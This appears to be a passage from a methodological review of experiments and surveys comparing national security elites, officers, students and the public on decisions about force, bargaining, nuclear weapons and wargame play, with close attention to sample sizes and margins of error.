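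In the main experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,458 of the online workers read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. In one version, for example, the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while in another the chance was 65%. The researchers also varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor. Participants rated their support for each action from 1 to 7. The table shows how much support changed when numbers replaced words.

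| Scenario | Officials | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 | −0.98 |
| Drone strike, middling odds | −0.55 | −0.86 |
| Aid to local forces, middling odds | +0.19 | −0.45 |
| All scenarios and odds | −0.10 | −0.45 |

In the hostage-rescue scenario, seeing numbers made both groups more cautious by nearly the same amount. The researchers also gave this scenario to the other 199 officials. When these officials saw numbers, their average support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and they were more willing to wait for further information.

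Friedman and colleagues conclude that the two groups generally reacted similarly, but this seems to overstate the similarity when results are averaged over all scenarios. The average effect among officials was about −0.1 and not significant (p = 0.49), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.2. The online workers' average effect of −0.45 lies just outside this range. The difference of 0.35 on a seven-point scale is small, but the evidence fits a weaker reaction among officials better than an identical one.

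The researchers also asked both groups to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Asking for numbers instead of words made people more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate. The officials were much more accurate than the online workers, so expertise clearly affected performance, but the researchers again found broadly similar treatment effects in the two groups.

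One of the gaps that Kertzer took from this research was estimated so precisely that Guntermann and Lenz repeated their analysis without it. A standard meta-analysis weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, so a gap with a standard error of 0.01 counts as much as a hundred gaps with standard errors of 0.1. A few large studies with almost no gap can therefore pull the average towards zero, even if gaps are common elsewhere. Leaving out this estimate barely changed the share of significant gaps, from 21 of 90 to 21 of 89. Guntermann and Lenz also calculated simple averages, which count every treatment equally, and these were larger than the weighted ones.

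In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of judgements under uncertainty, Friedman (2025) recruited 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A gap between officials and the public on such tasks may therefore depend partly on what the officials have recently been taught. The study also shows that elite experiments can be large. With 1,894 officials and as many members of the public, the margin of error for a gap on an evenly divided yes-or-no question would be about 6 points, compared with about 21 for the sample of 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public.

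### Threats, troop movements and allied support

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) studied how people judge whether another country will stand firm in a crisis. A government can make a threat more believable by making it in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing, or by spending resources in advance, for instance on mobilising troops. International relations scholars call the first tying hands and the second sinking costs. The researchers tested both signals on current and former members of the Israeli parliament and on the Israeli public.

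Both signals made both groups think the country was more resolved. But the members of parliament differed in how credible they found the signals, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did. This fits poorly with the argument from training, according to which people with more experience of crises should read such signals differently. It also suggests that a few extra hawks or doves could change the average in a small elite sample.

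In their 2026 work on elites' judgements of public opinion, Kertzer and colleagues included a more recent example, an experiment from the Chicago Council's 2018 survey. Elites and members of the public read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Half read that NATO supported military action to push out the invader, and half read that NATO opposed it. All then said whether the United States should send its military.

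NATO's support raised public support for the intervention by 19 percentage points, and the effect among elites was not significantly different. Elites were less willing than the public to intervene when NATO was opposed but about equally willing when it was in favour, so the estimated effect was somewhat larger among elites. Given the margin of error of about 10 points for samples of this size, the experiment can rule out a very large difference between the two effects but not a moderate one.

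The two groups differed more clearly in what they thought the public wanted. Elites expected NATO's support to raise public approval by 4 points, but it raised approval by 19. When NATO was in favour, elites underestimated public support for the intervention by 43 points and the public underestimated it by 28. When NATO was opposed, the errors were 28 points for elites and 13 for the public. Elites who thought of Americans as isolationist made larger errors. Elites who had served in the military also did, but only when NATO was in favour.

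An official who privately supports an intervention may still advise against it because they expect a backlash from voters. This would not show up in a vignette experiment where participants give only their own opinions. In a crisis game where players have to consider the reaction at home, officials and students could make different choices even if they held the same views on the intervention.

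## Officers, officials and students given the same tasks

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave American military officers and university students the same counterterrorism decision. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. Mintz and colleagues concluded that researchers who use students to play security officials may accept theories that would fail among real officials and reject others that are right. They allowed that students might still represent the public.

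Their experiment is part of the evidence for Kertzer's finding that gaps are especially large between officers and undergraduates. It is weaker evidence that officers are quicker to use force, because none of the options involved force.

### The counterterrorism problem

Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues (2005) describe the experiment in *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty*, a report to the National Defense University, which is a college for senior American officers. The 50 officers came from a leadership course there, and all but six were lieutenant colonels or colonels. The 46 students were taking political science courses at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee.

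Participants read that the government had to decide which technology to pursue in the war on terror. They could choose sensors at border crossings, environmental monitors or a system for local emergency responders, or they could do nothing. A grid held ratings of these four options on military, economic and political grounds. Participants could click on any of the 12 cells to reveal a short assessment with a score between −10 and +10. The software, called the Decision Board, recorded which cells they opened, in what order, and how long they took to decide. This method is called process tracing because it follows how people reach a decision as well as what they decide.

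| Choice | Students | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Border crossing sensors | 15 of 46 (33%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Environmental monitors | 3 of 46 (7%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Local emergency responders | 12 of 46 (26%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Do nothing | 16 of 46 (35%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Officers and students chose the monitors and the emergency responders at almost identical rates. They differed only in how many preferred the border sensors and how many preferred to do nothing.

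Doing nothing had the highest total score in the grid, so the students who chose it were following the ratings they had been given, while most officers were going against them. The officers weren't necessarily mistaken. Mintz (2012) reports in *The Pentagon Computerized Process Tracing Experiment* that they gave the most weight to the military ratings and the least to the economic ones, and the border sensors had positive military and political ratings. But these priorities don't fully explain the officers' choices. Vedlitz and colleagues also weighted the ratings as each participant had, and found that only a minority of officers had chosen the option that then scored highest.

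### How officers and students searched

The officers opened 9.0 of the 12 cells on average, and the students 11.3. Vedlitz and colleagues classified 82% of the officers and 60% of the students as satisficing, which means settling for the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. More of the officers (36%, against 15% of the students) also searched unevenly, opening many cells for some options and few for others. People tend to search like this when they drop an option because of one bad rating, whatever its other merits.

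It is hard to say whether the officers' behaviour reflects skill or carelessness. Vedlitz and colleagues suggest that people who know a field need less information and are more realistic about compromise. Mintz, summarising the same project seven years later, counts the behaviour among the officers' biases and adds that they often ignored critical information. The setting may also have mattered. The students worked in a university computer lab, while the officers took part online through their college, and busy people may read less when unsupervised.

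Vedlitz and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to read either that the technologies would almost certainly work or that many scientists doubted it, so the experiment can show whether the groups reacted alike. When success was uncertain, students shifted toward comparing several options on one criterion, such as cost, while officers shifted toward reading more about one option before moving to the next. The researchers measured this on an index from −1 (only comparing by criterion) to +1 (only reading option by option). Under uncertainty, the students' score fell from 0.42 to −0.01 and the officers' rose from −0.17 to 0.42.

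The difference-in-differences is therefore about 1.0, half the length of the scale. The published test statistics imply a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6, so this is one of the clearer cases of a nonzero B3. However, the result concerns how people searched rather than what they chose.

The two groups reacted much more alike to wording. Vedlitz and colleagues told some participants that Congress had a 90% chance of funding at least one of the options, and told others that it had a 10% chance of funding none, which is equivalent. By the researchers' calculation, the positive version raised the share of "correct" choices from 15% to 46% among students and from 11% to 38% among officers, although they defined "correct" slightly differently for the two groups. If training made people less sensitive to wording, as Riker's argument implies, the officers should have reacted less. But this isn't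 a clean test, because the negative version also mentioned a weak economy and the cost of the war in Iraq, which are reasonable grounds for choosing differently.

### Whether "doing something" is escalation

None of the four options was violent or threatening, so none counts as escalation. The technologies would detect weapons of mass destruction or help with the domestic response. The task had no opponent who could be threatened or retaliate. Vedlitz and colleagues describe it as essentially a budgeting decision, in which experienced officials "never leave money on the table". They also suggest that the officers thought any measure against terrorism was better than delay, or that their training had taught them to act quickly.

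These explanations predict different behaviour in a crisis. An officer who dislikes leaving a budget unspent has no particular reason to order a strike, whereas one with a general preference for action might order a strike if the only alternative were to wait. The second officer might just as well open negotiations if the scenario offered them. To test whether a preference for action leads to escalation, a researcher would have to include both peaceful and violent ways to act.

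In *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, Roblyer (2009) asked American officers and civilian defence staff whether to go ahead with an attack that was likely to kill foreign civilians. Their support rose with the value of the target and fell as expected civilian casualties increased. When target value and expected casualties were both high, participants who had read that their side was losing the war were more likely to support the attack than those who had read that it was winning. Roblyer found a similar effect in six years of data on Israeli attacks during the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. He had no student group, so his experiments can't show whether students would have weighed civilian casualties differently.

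### Age, sex and training

Vedlitz and colleagues compared the officers' and students' choices without adjusting for age or sex, so the gap of 27 percentage points in choosing to do nothing could partly reflect differences in the groups' age and sex. Sex is unlikely to account for much of it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 90% of the officers and half of the students were men. For sex alone to produce the gap, about 1% of men and 68% of women in each group would have had to choose to do nothing, a difference so large that it is hard to believe.

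Age is a bigger problem because the groups barely overlap. Most undergraduates are around twenty, and American officers usually need at least fifteen years of service to become lieutenant colonels. The gap could therefore come from military training, from twenty more years of life, or from a taste for action that led some people to join the armed forces. A sample of civilians in their forties would have helped to separate the effect of training from that of age, much as Renshon's matched adults did in his study of sunk costs, but it would not have separated the effect of training from that of the taste for action that led officers to join.

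Researchers can also test whether knowledge of a subject matters by giving officers some problems from their own field and some from outside it. If expertise is as domain-specific as it is in chess, officers should search for information and choose differently from students on familiar problems, but not on unfamiliar ones. Mintz ran such an experiment on high-ranking officers in 2004, varying whether the decision was familiar. Because all the participants were officers, the traits that separate officers from students could not explain a difference between the two problems. Mintz lists the experiment in his later summary but does not give the result there. Even a clear effect of familiarity would not show how much of the gap between officers and students it explains, because that would require giving students both problems too.

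### Bargaining over a hundred dollars

One weakness of the counterterrorism task is that nobody gained or lost anything by their choice. Games with payoffs avoid this. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $100 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. A purely selfish person would accept a dollar, but most people refuse low offers.

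The researchers recruited 102 people with an average of 21 years' experience. Of these, 67 were working or had worked in government, including former members of the House of Representatives and people from the State Department and the Treasury. Another 27 were senior corporate strategists, whom the researchers count as elites because they make broad strategic decisions, and eight came from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. The researchers compared this group with 132 students.

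Each person played both roles against anonymous members of their own group. Responders named the smallest offer they would accept, which the researchers called a demand. If the other player offered at least that much, the two split the money as proposed. At the end of the study, the researchers drew one game at random and paid its two players.

Elites demanded $31 on average, compared with $25 for students. They also offered more, $43 compared with $39. Both differences were statistically significant, and in both cases elites behaved less like selfish players than students did. This contradicts the prediction that experienced negotiators behave more like the rational actors of economic theory.

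The game is closer to a decision about war than the choice of border sensors is. Some theories treat war as a failure to reach a deal that would have left both sides better off. In those terms, a player who demands more is readier to risk a fight. Elites demanded more than students, but they also offered more. Their average offer exceeded their average demand by about $12, compared with about $14 for students, so elites bargaining with one another would not necessarily have failed much more often than students would have. The average student's offer was only $8 above the average elite's demand, which suggests that a student facing an elite would have had less room for error. These averages aren't enough to calculate the rate of failed bargains, which also depends on how widely offers and demands varied within each group.

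### Patience, strategic reasoning and experience

LeVeck and colleagues measured patience with 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days. The larger sum rose from $100.17 to $123.07. On average, elites chose to wait 10.5 times and students 6.5 times.

The researchers measured strategic reasoning with six guessing games like the one in which players try to pick two-thirds of the average. Each game used a different multiplier, from a quarter to seven-quarters. The researchers then sorted people by how many steps ahead they usually seemed to think, from none (level 0) to two or more (level 2).

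| Level of reasoning | Students | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 53% | 22% |
| Level 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Level 2 | 7% | 18% |

Elites' greater patience and strategic reasoning do not explain their higher demands. Within both groups, people who were more patient or thought further ahead tended to demand less, since a low demand makes a deal more likely. When LeVeck and colleagues adjusted for both traits, the estimated gap in demands grew from about $6 to $11.

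The published figures can also be used to test whether weighting corrects a student sample. Among students, the estimated average demand was $28 at level 0, $21 at level 1 and $18 at level 2. Weighting these three groups to match their shares among elites lowers the students' average from $24.50 to about $22, but the elites' actual average was $31. Weighting therefore makes the estimate worse, even though it uses a trait that clearly matters and varies among students. This happens because some other trait raises elites' demands, and students have little or none of it.

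LeVeck and colleagues think this trait is experience. Elites with longer careers demanded more and offered more. Because age and experience rise together among elites, the researchers also tested 1,007 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who varied widely in age but mostly lacked experience of high-level policy or business. In their estimates, elites twice as old demanded about $17 more, while online workers twice as old demanded only $3 more. Age alone does not seem to explain why older elites demanded more.

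Elites may learn over a career to demand more, or people who demand more may have longer careers, and LeVeck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. When they adjusted for age, elites seemed to demand $13 less than students. That figure depends on extrapolating the estimated effect of age across a range that includes almost no students.

Income is another possible explanation. Of the 92 elites who stated their income, 62 were in the top category of $200,000 or more. A small chance of $25 matters little to such people, so they may prefer to turn it down to make a point about fairness. LeVeck and colleagues found no significant link between income and demands after adjusting for age, but with two-thirds of these elites in a single category, there was little variation to test. In an actual crisis, rejecting a deal could lead to deaths, so the game may be a poor guide to how the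 same people would behave.

### Treaties and lobbying

In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), elites and students differed in their traits but showed similar patterns in their decisions. The researchers asked 509 students and 92 American policy elites about international trade agreements. Participants were more willing to ratify agreements that included a means of enforcement. Those who reasoned more strategically were also more willing to ratify, and this effect was twice as large as that of enforcement. Patient participants tended to prefer agreements with more countries.

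The patterns were similar among elites, and Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues conclude that some student samples can be useful for studying elites' preferences under some conditions. Druckman and Kam had this kind of case in mind, because both patience and strategic reasoning vary among students. But the elite sample was too small to show that the reactions were equal. If half of each group had read about an enforceable treaty and everyone had answered yes or no, with opinion evenly divided, the 95% margin of error for the difference-in-differences would have been about 22 percentage points.

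Strategic reasoners were more willing to ratify, and a larger share of elites than of students were strategic reasoners. Other things being equal, a student sample would therefore underestimate elites' support for the same treaty, with or without enforcement, even if both groups reacted to enforcement in the same way.

The treaty study and the bargaining study probably report on many of the same people, so they should not count as two independent findings that elites are more patient and strategic. In the bargaining study, LeVeck and colleagues measured both traits in 509 students, in addition to the 132 who played the ultimatum game. The treaty study also sampled 509 students, and the two teams share four researchers.

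Members of parliament did worse than students in another game, a lobbying experiment by Helland and colleagues that is also in Kertzer's meta-analysis. In games of this kind, a lobbyist typically knows something that a politician doesn't and can send a true or false message about it. The politician has to decide how far to believe the message, given what the lobbyist stands to gain. Lobbyists approach members of parliament all the time, but the members usually know who the lobbyist is and can remember who misled them before. An anonymous game may remove the information their skill depends on, as random positions do for chess masters.

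### How large the gaps in levels are

In most of these tasks, students and elites start from different levels, a problem that the defence of student samples does not resolve. The table gives each group's average or share and a 95% margin of error, calculated from the published figures, for the gap between students and the officers or elites. Online workers took part only in the games.

| Measure | Students | Online workers | Officers or elites | Gap with students |
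|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to do nothing | 35% | – | 8% | −27 points (± 16) |
| Cells opened, out of 12 | 11.3 | – | 9.0 | −2.3 (± 1.2) |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $24.50 | $26.80 | $30.60 | +$6.10 (± 4.50) |
| Offer to the other player | $38.70 | $43.00 | $43.10 | +$4.40 (± 4.10) |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | +4.0 (± 1.3) |

None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. The true gap in doing nothing could be anywhere from 11 to 42 points, and the gap in offers could be close to zero.

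Non-elites, like elites, differ among themselves, so the gap between the two depends on the choice of non-elite group. Online workers offered as much as elites did, so comparing elites only with online workers would have shown no gap in offers. It would also have shown a larger gap in patience than the comparison with students did.

The differences between professionals and students have mixed implications for escalation, so they don't show that professionals in general are either more hawkish or more restrained. The officers preferred to act, but peacefully. The elites in the ultimatum game demanded more, which could make a conflict more likely, but also offered more, which could prevent one. Elites' greater patience could have either effect.

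The margins of error are also valid only if the participants were drawn at random from larger groups, and they were not. The officers had all taken the same leadership course, and the students in each experiment all attended the same university. LeVeck and colleagues found their elites through professional networks, contact lists and conference attendance lists, so people willing to spend time on games for a small chance of winning $100 are probably overrepresented. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have smaller margins of error but might be just as unrepresentative.

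Repeating the experiments on different groups would be more informative. Vedlitz and colleagues mention only one earlier comparison. In 1995, Mintz, Geva and Redd used a version of the same software with college students and Air Force commanders, and obtained similar results from both. The decision problem was different, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But the 27-point gap in the later experiment may be due to its particular problem, or to the 96 people who took part, as much as to differences between officers and students in general.

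## Surveys of elite and public views on using force

Opinion surveys can compare elites and the public on hundreds of questions, while an experiment usually covers only a few decisions. But surveys measure only levels of opinion, not the effects of a treatment. Kertzer's article combines a meta-analysis of experiments with an analysis of such surveys. According to Guntermann and Lenz, he matched 1,504 foreign-policy questions that both groups had answered in twelve waves of the Chicago Council's surveys, from 1975 to 2018. The respondents were 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public.

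Kertzer calculated the correlation between elite and public attitudes in each wave, treating each question as one observation and comparing the two groups' average answers. A correlation of 1 means that the averages lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The raw correlations ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. The public's policy preferences were therefore a fairly good guide to elites' preferences in 1986, but a poor one in 2016.

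### Adjusting for education, sex, income and age

Kertzer adjusted the attitudes for education, sex, income and age to see how much of the gaps a composition effect could explain. Researchers usually do this by pooling both groups' answers to a question and running a regression, which estimates how much each trait changes support when the others stay the same. They then multiply each estimate by the difference between the groups' averages on that trait. The sum is the part of the gap that composition explains.

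Suppose that 70% of elites and 50% of the public support sending troops to defend an ally, and that the regression gives the following invented estimates.

| Trait | Elites | Public | Effect on support | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | 90% | 30% | +20 points | 12 points |
| Is a man | 80% | 50% | +5 points | 1.5 points |
| Has a high income | 60% | 20% | +5 points | 2 points |
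| Average age | 60 | 45 | −1 point per ten years | −1.5 points |

The four traits explain 14 of the 20 points. If the public had the same mix of education, sex, income and age as the elites, 64% would support sending troops, and the remaining gap would be 6 points. After repeating this for every question in a wave, the researcher can correlate the elites' averages with the public's adjusted averages.

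Kertzer's correlations were much higher after the adjustment. Guntermann and Lenz give a range from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986, but this seems to leave out 2016. Kertzer's chart appears to show an adjusted correlation of 0.58 for that year.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one group's answers that a linear fit on the other group's answers explains. The adjustment cut the unexplained share by about half in 1986, from 36% to 19%, but by less than a quarter in 2016, from 86% to 66%. Composition therefore explains much of the disagreement in 1986 and rather little in 2016. These figures measure how differently the two groups rank the policies, not how many percentage points the adjustment took off the average gap.

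An adjustment like this raises a correlation only because education, sex, income and age affect support more on some questions than on others. If these traits raised elites' support by 14 points on every question, removing that difference would not change the correlation.

One objection to the adjustment is that it may remove some of the effect of expertise along with that of composition. Kertzer treats education as a background trait, but a degree in international relations is also one way people become experts. On this view, the adjustment overstates the role of composition.

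The adjustment also relies heavily on members of the public who resemble elites. If 90% of elites have a degree, the estimated effect of education comes mostly from comparing members of the public who have degrees with those who don't. That estimate is accurate for elites only if education changes their views in the same way as it changes the public's.

### Why a high correlation does not mean equal levels

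Suppose that 20%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 70% of the public support five different military actions, and that elites' support is 15 points higher for each. Majorities of elites support four of the actions, while majorities of the public support only two. Yet the correlation is 1, as its formula shows:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the public's support for each action, y is the elites' support, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the five actions. If every y is 15 points higher than its x, ȳ is also 15 points higher than x̄, so each y − ȳ equals the matching x − x̄. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore equal, and the correlation is 1. In Kertzer's equation, the 15 points are B2, and a B2 that is the same for every question doesn't affect the correlation. The correlation would also be 1 if elites supported every action exactly half as often as the public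 did.

Correlations also depend on which questions a survey includes. Suppose elite support differs from public support by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the questions cover both very popular and very unpopular policies, and public support has a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.93. If public support has a standard deviation of only 10 points, the correlation will be about 0.71, even though the two groups disagree just as much on a typical question. Part of the difference between 1986 and 2016 could therefore come from the choice of questions.

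Guntermann and Lenz repeated Kertzer's comparison with different data. They compared the average answers of elites and non-elites in the untreated control groups of the paired experiments. The correlation was 0.87 across all the experiments and 0.86 after they removed the treatments they thought did not belong. They did not adjust for any traits, and only some of the experiments concerned foreign policy.

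Guntermann and Lenz conclude that gaps between elites and non-elites in political attitudes are smaller than those Kertzer found in foreign policy. The correlation between the two groups' answers shows that answers common among non-elites tend to be common among elites. It doesn't establish that the gaps are smaller, because it would be just as high if elites had scored 15 points higher throughout. A researcher who wants to know whether the levels are equal should look at the percentage-point gap on each question. Guntermann and Lenz point to the experiment by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz as an important case in which the two groups chose very differently.

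### German parliamentarians and citizens on nuclear weapons

The United States keeps about 20 nuclear bombs at an air base in Germany, and German aircraft would deliver them under a NATO arrangement. Onderco and Smetana (2021), in *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe*, put the same questions about these weapons to 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, and to 2,020 citizens. The members surveyed roughly matched the whole house by party, gender and region.

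Respondents imagined a war between NATO and Russia in the Baltic states. They then rated four statements about when using nuclear weapons could be legitimate, on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered that they didn't know. In one statement, NATO explodes a nuclear weapon over an unpopulated area to try to stop a Russian invasion. In another, it uses nuclear weapons against Russian military units to gain an advantage. In the other two, NATO responds to Russian nuclear use, either by exploding a weapon over an unpopulated area after Russia has done the same, or by striking Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, after a nuclear attack on NATO troops.

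In all four scenarios, most people in both groups disagreed with using the weapons, and "strongly disagree" was the most common answer. On average, 7% of parliamentarians and 14% of citizens agreed. The parliamentarians were therefore more restrained, but many more citizens had no opinion. The table shows agreement among all respondents and among those who gave an opinion. The second set of figures is calculated from the published percentages.

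| Statement | Parliamentarians, all | Citizens, all | Parliamentarians with an opinion | Citizens with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use is legitimate (average of four scenarios) | 7% | 14% | 8% | 19% |
| An explosion in response to a similar Russian one is legitimate | 13% | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| The weapons deter nuclear attacks on NATO | 57% | 34% | 59% | 45% |
| The weapons give Germany political weight in NATO | 53% | 37% | 54% | 48% |
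| The weapons should go without preconditions | 32% | 41% | 35% | 57% |

Leaving out people without an opinion widens the gap on nuclear use from 7 to 11 points but narrows the gap on deterring nuclear attacks from 23 to 14. It also affects whether some gaps appear statistically significant. Onderco and Smetana's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, a later summary of their research for general readers, reports no statistically significant gap on Germany's political weight. That is hard to reconcile with the gap among all respondents (53% against 37%) but consistent with the gap among those with an opinion (54% against 48%), which has a margin of error of about 10 points.

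Small elite samples are a problem in these surveys, as they are in experiments. On the explosion in response to a Russian one, the gap in agreement between parliamentarians and citizens is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for disagreement, which was 71% among parliamentarians and 54% among citizens.

These results also show why one correlation can't summarize a whole survey. Onderco and Smetana give separate percentages for parliamentarians and citizens on ten of their statements. The correlation between the two groups' agreement across the ten is 0.71, well within Kertzer's raw range, but the gaps run from 1 to 23 percentage points and differ in direction. Parliamentarians had more faith than citizens in nuclear weapons as a deterrent but were less willing to use them, so calling either group more "hawkish" would be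 ambiguous without saying which attitude is meant.

Onderco and Smetana suggest that parliamentarians oppose nuclear use more strongly because they know more about its consequences and hear more often from diplomats that it is unacceptable, a norm scholars call the nuclear taboo. The explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. The German government and the United States, not the Bundestag, would decide together on nuclear use. Onderco and Smetana argue that ministers would probably share the parliamentarians' views, since most ministers are career politicians and opposition to nuclear use was strong in every party.

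In a second article, *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022), Smetana and Onderco conclude that the gaps are important enough for scholars to survey both groups. Their emphasis differs from Kertzer's view that political scientists exaggerate such gaps, but the two positions are compatible because Kertzer's correlations concern the ranking of many policies, while a gap on nuclear use concerns the level of support for one policy.

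### Comparing the same country at the same time

A survey's date can affect its results as much as the choice of respondents. YouGov questioned the German parliamentarians in June and July 2020 and the citizens that October, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to an article in the defence and security magazine War on the Rocks, just under 40% of Germans in 2020 thought the American weapons contributed to deterrence, compared with about 60% in 2022. Attitudes later began to move back. Comparing parliamentarians in 2020 with citizens in 2022 would have suggested that the two groups agreed about deterrence, but only because public opinion had changed in between.

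Comparing elites in one country with the public in another is even less reliable. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, more than half of Americans preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to a ground invasion with heavy American casualties. Most of the difference between that result and the 7% of German parliamentarians who accepted nuclear use must come from the country and the scenario rather than from elite status, because only 14% of German citizens accepted it. Germans have long been unusually opposed to nuclear weapons. *German public opinion on nuclear weapons* reports that they opposed hypothetical nuclear use in almost every survey it covers from 2000 to 2023.

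### American officers and strategists

The best American comparison is Logan (2025), *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, which ran parallel survey experiments on two samples of the public, one from before the war in Ukraine and one from after it began, and on a sample of senior military officers and strategists, also from after it began. The later public sample is the fairer comparison for the officers and strategists because both groups had seen the war.

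Members of the American public were willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Elites were also more reluctant than the public in Germany, although the elites there were politicians and the German public is much more opposed to nuclear weapons than the American public. The American result also counts against the idea that military people are generally quicker to use force.

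Logan compares professionals with the general public, so the comparison can't show the effect of military service itself. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to compare officers with civilian officials who know as much about nuclear weapons.

In Logan's public samples, people who knew more about nuclear weapons, or who considered the subject more important, were less likely to support using them and so answered more like the elites. If knowledge makes people more cautious, a public sample with enough well-informed people could help to predict how professionals would answer. But Logan did not assign knowledge at random, and people who already fear nuclear war may read more about it.

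Elites and citizens may still weigh some considerations similarly even if they differ in their support for nuclear use. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four survey experiments by Tobias Risse and Christoph Valentin Steinert on arms exports, with citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany. Human rights violations and the benefits to the exporting country both affected support for a sale, but the researchers found no evidence that the two groups balanced them differently. Because the experiments were about selling arms rather than using them, they are only indirect evidence about decisions in a crisis.

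### How public opinion affects what elites support

Elites and the public also influence each other. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested how elites react to public opinion in an experiment with members of the British parliament and with British and American government employees who worked on policy. All three samples were elites, so the experiment does not measure how far elites differ from the public.

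Participants took the role of national security adviser to the American president or the British prime minister. In one scenario, Iran ignored an explicit nuclear warning and attacked American or British bases with missiles and chemical weapons, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The leader could respond with a few nuclear missiles, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage, or with many conventional missiles, which would cause less collateral damage but had only a moderate chance of success. The researchers randomly varied whether a fictional poll showed high (81%) or low public support for a nuclear response.

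High public support made participants in all three samples significantly more willing to endorse the nuclear option. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion had a significant effect on British government employees, but not on British parliamentarians or American government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations become more important once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. The results don't show that British government employees and parliamentarians differ, because even a small difference between two effects can leave one significant and the other not. Showing that they differ would require testing the difference directly, as in a paired experiment.

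An elite's answer to a survey question about force may depend partly on what that person thinks the public wants. Most surveys don't show respondents a poll of public opinion, so they rely on their own impressions. In paired American surveys covering 24 questions, Kertzer and colleagues found that elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because of stereotypes about ordinary Americans.

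## Crisis games with expert, student and public players

In a vignette experiment, the researcher usually tells participants what their options are and how likely each is to work. Players in a crisis game have to work out more of this themselves, so a lack of expertise could affect their decisions more. Researchers who design these games disagree about whether players need to resemble real decision-makers, and only a few games provide evidence either way.

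### What a game asks of its players

In the International Crisis Wargame, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, teams of four to six people act as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. A nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State, has started an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. Each team receives a booklet about both countries' economies and armed forces. It then chooses from sixteen actions, including diplomacy, sanctions and nuclear attack, and writes a plan explaining what it hopes to achieve.

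One of the actions is to put nuclear forces on alert. To judge whether this is wise, a team needs to know that an alert can protect the weapons from a surprise attack but also makes an accident more likely. The team also has to guess whether Other State would see the alert as a precaution or as preparation for a strike. No booklet could cover all of this, so players also rely on what they already know or believe.

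Players in this game filled many gaps in the scenarios with their own assumptions. In a second, more violent scenario, a little over 30% of the teams that had no cyber weapon against Other State's nuclear command system included one in their plans anyway. American players had trouble seeing why a country would fight over a region without a strategic asset, and focused on a port that only the booklet mentioned. When asked, 59% of players said they had thought of a particular real country. If officers and students make different assumptions, their plans in a game could differ more than their answers to a vignette would.

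A game may also help inexperienced players by giving them more time and letting them discuss the problem. Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with a survey that used the same material. In the game, 97.5% of participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, versus 73% in the survey. Teams can also restrain a rash member. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

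Andrew Reddie, who helped design the online game SIGNAL, makes a different case for games in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019). He argues that people who write down a response to a scenario have nothing to win or lose, whereas players with something to win are more likely to show how they would really respond. That is a good reason to expect players to try harder, but those who want a high score may also take risks that nobody responsible for a real country would take. This could be true of officers as well as students.

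### The dispute over who should play

Governments have traditionally invited officials and officers to play wargames. Because they have seldom repeated a game under the same conditions, the results are hard to explain. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed running games online as experiments, with enough players to compare many games that differ in a single detail. Senior officials are too few and too busy to fill that many games, so most players would have to be other people.

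Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019), in *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, questioned whether online workers are suitable players for research on national and international security. Running more games would not resolve this objection, because it would not remove any differences between online workers and officials.

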